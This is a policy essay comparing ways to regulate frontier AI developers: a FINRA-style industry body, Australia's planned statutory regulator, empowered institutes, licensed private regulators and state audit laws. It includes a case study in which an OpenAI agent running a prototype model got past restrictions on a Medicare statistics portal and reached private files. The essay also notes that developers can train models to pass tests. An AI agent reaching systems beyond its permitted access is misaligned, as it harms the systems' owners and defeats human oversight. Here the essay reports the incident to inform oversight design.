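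The idea quickly won support from people who usually disagree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, to put the new body under the SEC. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favoured a stronger regulator, a federal agency that from its first day could block a model's release.

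Hassabis's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would still be following the scheme. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote the most detailed critique, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, for the Council on Foreign Relations. Two of them had been senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper accepts that a FINRA-style body could work, but proposes dividing its jobs. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest would run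 the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research institution with security expertise, could work with a civil liberties group.

They would also tie developers' funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Access would cover unreleased models that developers use internally. This would greatly extend Hassabis's plan, which mainly concerns models about to go on the market.

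### A new statutory regulator

Australia's government largely reversed its position on new AI laws within a year. Its national plan of December 2025 dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing privacy, consumer and safety laws. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the plan also created an AI safety institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator on 10 November 2026.

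Frontier developers that want to operate in Australia would have six duties, as Piper Alderman lists them:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

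The regulator would impose "significant penalties" for breaches, and the existing institute would do the independent assessments. Supporters of a statutory regulator can say that elected politicians decide its purpose in public and that developers cannot opt out. This division of work would also let the institute's engineers keep talking to developers' engineers while the regulator decides on penalties.

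The government has not decided most of the details that would determine how strict the regulator is. It has not defined a frontier company or set the penalties or the deadline for reporting. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked in Information Age who would do the testing.

### Institutes with powers, licensed regulators and private audits

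A government could instead give legal powers to the institute it already has. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he wanted a law to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and to put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but the agreements are still voluntary. An existing institute would start with experienced testers, whereas a new agency would have to recruit them. The law could be short, perhaps granting only a right to test models and demand documents, and leaving fines to another body. But the staff would have to break the habit of asking only for what a company is likely to give. Developers might also volunteer less information once anything they said could lead to a penalty.

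Under regulatory markets, developers would buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government might set a maximum rate of some kind of accident that these regulators must not exceed. Clark and Hadfield argue that governments lack the money and technical knowledge to invent good methods of oversight, while private regulators could attract investors and would profit from finding cheaper and better ways to check a model. Several countries could also recognise the same private regulator, so developers would not need a separate set of checks in each.

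The threat of losing its licence is supposed to stop a private regulator from being lenient to keep clients. Suppose the licence is worth $200 million to the regulator's owners, and passing a doubtful model would keep a client worth $10 million. Strictness is then more profitable only if leniency carries more than a 5 per cent chance of losing the licence. If officials would withdraw the licence in one proven case in ten, they would have to catch more than half of all lenient decisions to make leniency unprofitable. With only two or three private regulators in the market, officials might be very reluctant to close one.

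Some American states have based their AI safety laws on developers' own commitments. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits. An audit law is quick to set up because it uses private firms and the developer's own documents, and the state needs only enough staff to read the reports and sue. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework can honestly pass a company whose framework demands very little.

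### Who controls each design

| Design | Who sets its goals | Who can dismiss its head | Who pays | What it can compel | Where staff come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded body | Its board, under a federal agency | Probably the board | Mostly developers | Nothing at first, later a test before US release | Developers and universities |
| Australia's regulator | Parliament | Undecided | Undecided | The six duties, with penalties | Undecided, with testers from the institute |
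| Institute with legal powers | Legislature and ministers | Usually a minister | Taxpayers | Whatever the new law adds | Its present staff |
| Licensed private regulators | Government | Their owners | Developers, as customers | What the licence allows | The private market |
| State-supervised audits | State law and the developer's own framework | The audit firm's owners | Developers | Reports and fines, through the state | Audit and security firms |

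The president could still influence the industry-funded body even though it would be private. He could not dismiss its head directly, but since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* he can probably dismiss the SEC commissioners who would supervise it. Like FINRA, an AI body set up on the same terms would need the SEC's approval to change its rules.

In the two designs with private checkers, a developer that dislikes a strict auditor or private regulator can hire a different one the next year. The state could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, or by making developers explain each change in public. Developers couldn't switch away from an industry-funded body because there would be only one, but a handful of them would supply most of its money.

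### How FINRA has performed

The best practical argument for FINRA is that it has the resources to inspect often. The SEC, which supervises investment advisers directly rather than through a body like FINRA, examined only about 9 per cent of them in 2010. In the same period, FINRA was examining around half of brokerage firms each year. Frequent inspections are not necessarily thorough, but a regulator that inspects each firm only once a decade will miss a great deal.

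Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at the biggest firms.

Firmer evidence comes from a new rule that let FINRA label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not label any firm in the first year, though SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label based on public information. SLCG advises law firms that sue over securities, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers. The rule also let firms avoid the label by cutting staff, so some may have improved. Even so, it seems very unlikely that no firm should have been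 labelled.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied misconduct among American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit it again. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year. These findings seem to count against having FINRA license advisers. But the study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, and few government regulators publish such detailed information about individuals.

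FINRA has also missed a major fraud. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor's Dallas office received credible warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by the Stanford group, which turned out to be a Ponzi scheme of about $7 billion. A review FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that staff had failed to pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted whether the certificates were securities and so within their remit. An AI body set up to review models before release could likewise put aside a warning about a model nobody planned to release.

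FINRA's record is mixed, and nobody knows whether a government agency with the same budget would have done better. FINRA also has two advantages that the AI body would lack at first. A brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end its business, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary scheme and carry on. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so it can survive losing any one of them. The analogy is weak on method too, because FINRA mostly checks records against rules about conduct that the industry has known for decades, while there is no settled way to show that a new AI model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have evaluators certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model at a single moment.

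### American federal policy since September 2026

Hassabis hoped to have the new body running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House has so far chosen a looser arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety.

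Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission is one of its leaders. The force is a coordinating group, not a regulator. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what role the federal government should play, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

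Officials said the force would treat industry as the main manager of the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It will also review how the government hears about hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing legal authority. The force can continue beyond 120 days or pass its functions to a government agency.

Jay Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compared AI with the early days of flight, saying, "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." The US did promote both until 1996, when Congress put safety first. Clayton added that the SEC had also combined raising capital with protecting investors.

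An industry-funded body would suit several of the people involved. Wiles, who was reviewing the FINRA-style plan in July, will receive the task force's report. In October, Bessent called on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. But the task force could equally recommend keeping the accord as it is, and it cannot make testing compulsory by itself. The SEC's powers concern securities, so requiring models to pass a test before release would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

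### The Medicare incident under two designs

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an agent to collect Australian public health data. The agent, which ran on a prototype model still in training, visited three government websites. On a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer, it got past restrictions and reached private files. The files held no sensitive personal data, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026).

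OpenAI said it found the breach only in August, while checking its models for misaligned behaviour. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an agency's general address. The message reached the national cyber security centre several days later, and a minister and then the prime minister heard after that, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), but this explains at most a day of the delay. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the formal notice, when OpenAI already knew of the breach.

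Nobody with the power to punish OpenAI investigated whether it had broken the law. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The table compares these events with what would probably have happened under Hassabis's body in its voluntary stage and under Australia's planned regulator. The dates when the agent got in (15 June) and OpenAI found out (15 August) are assumptions, because an exact date is available only for the e-mail. Australia's 72-hour reporting deadline is also an assumption.

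| Date | What happened | Industry-funded body | Australian regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | The agent gets in and nobody notices | The same, since OpenAI has not submitted the model | The same, though OpenAI has a duty to control models in training |
| 15 August | OpenAI finds the breach | OpenAI may tell the body | OpenAI has three days to report |
| 18 August | The government does not know | The body can ask for details but not demand them, and need not tell Australia | The regulator knows, and the institute can evaluate the model |
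| 10 September | OpenAI sends an e-mail | The same | The regulator has had 23 days to investigate |
| Afterwards | No penalty | No penalty | A penalty if OpenAI's controls were inadequate |

The industry-funded body would have changed little. Its tests might have found the model's tendency to get round restrictions, but only when OpenAI was ready to release the model, after the agent had already been inside the portal. Compulsory testing before release would not have solved this timing problem either. The changes that Nguyen and colleagues propose would help more, because they would give evaluators access to unreleased systems and allied governments seats on the body, but somebody would still have to make developers report incidents.

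Australia's regulator would have learned of the breach 64 days after it happened instead of 87. That is a gain, but most of the delay would remain, because a company's duty to report starts only when it knows about a breach. To shorten the first 61 days, a regulator would have to make developers look for breaches, for example by requiring them to review, within 24 hours, every outside system that an agent in training had contacted. Government agencies would also have to get better at detecting intruders themselves.

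A reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for breaches, since it only has to report the ones it finds. The government's review of the incident suggested two remedies. One is a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, which would make it riskier not to look. The other is protection for companies that report promptly, which would limit how regulators could use a report against the company that made it. A parliamentary committee also recommended such protection, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement in November did not mention it. The law could combine the two remedies by protecting reports while still penalising companies that fail to look for breaches.

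What the duty covers also depends on how the law defines an incident. California's law on frontier AI mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A breach of a statistics portal that hurt nobody might not have counted, even though an agent escaping its limits without doing damage is the kind of warning a regulator needs. Australia has not yet defined an incident.

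Enforcement would also depend on where OpenAI does business. The training presumably took place outside Australia, where an Australian inspector could not demand entry. But OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. If a smaller country passed the same law, a developer might ignore it.

### Trade-offs

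The designs that are quickest to set up are also the easiest to undo. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force with an announcement, and he or his successor could close it the same way. A voluntary standards body could begin testing as soon as a few developers agreed, but any of them could leave. A statute takes longer to pass, but it binds everyone, including the next government.

Hassabis expects to get both by starting with voluntary tests and making them compulsory soon afterwards. The American electricity industry took decades to make that change. In 1968, power companies set up a council to write voluntary reliability standards. Congress gave the standards legal force only in 2005, after a blackout in August 2003 had cut off about 50 million people. The change may come faster for AI because politicians are already paying attention, but developers used to a voluntary scheme would have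 a say in whether it changed.

A private body's binding decisions can also be challenged in court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned that a private organisation would have the last word in enforcing federal law. If the same reasoning applied to an AI body, a developer whose model failed the test could ask for a government review, and the government would need its own experts to carry it out. Waiting for that review would remove some of the speed that made a private body attractive.

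A regulator of any of the five designs would have to recruit from the same pool of testers, many of whom now work for developers. An industry-funded body could pay enough to hire them, but they would then be judging former colleagues on salaries funded by those colleagues' employers. An agency that hired only people with no ties to developers would be more independent but might miss the faults an insider would look for. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a career, with conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships for people who promise to serve. This seems right, but the first graduates would arrive years after the first regulator needed them.

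Evaluators also have to choose between publishing what they find and keeping it secret. A report that explains exactly how a model helped to design a weapon would be dangerous, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving ratings to the public, details to the developer and the most dangerous findings to officials with security clearance. They want to fix these levels of disclosure before the first secret finding, because they expect officials to classify more and more if nobody has set a limit. Even then, the public would have to trust a rating without seeing all the evidence for it.

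A regulator also has to decide how exact its rules should be. With a numerical pass mark, developers know what they must do and courts have a standard to apply, but developers can train their models to pass the test, and a new model may be dangerous in a way that the test does not measure. A general duty to manage serious risks covers dangers nobody has thought of yet, but companies have more room to dispute what it requires, and cautious officials have more reason to delay acting.
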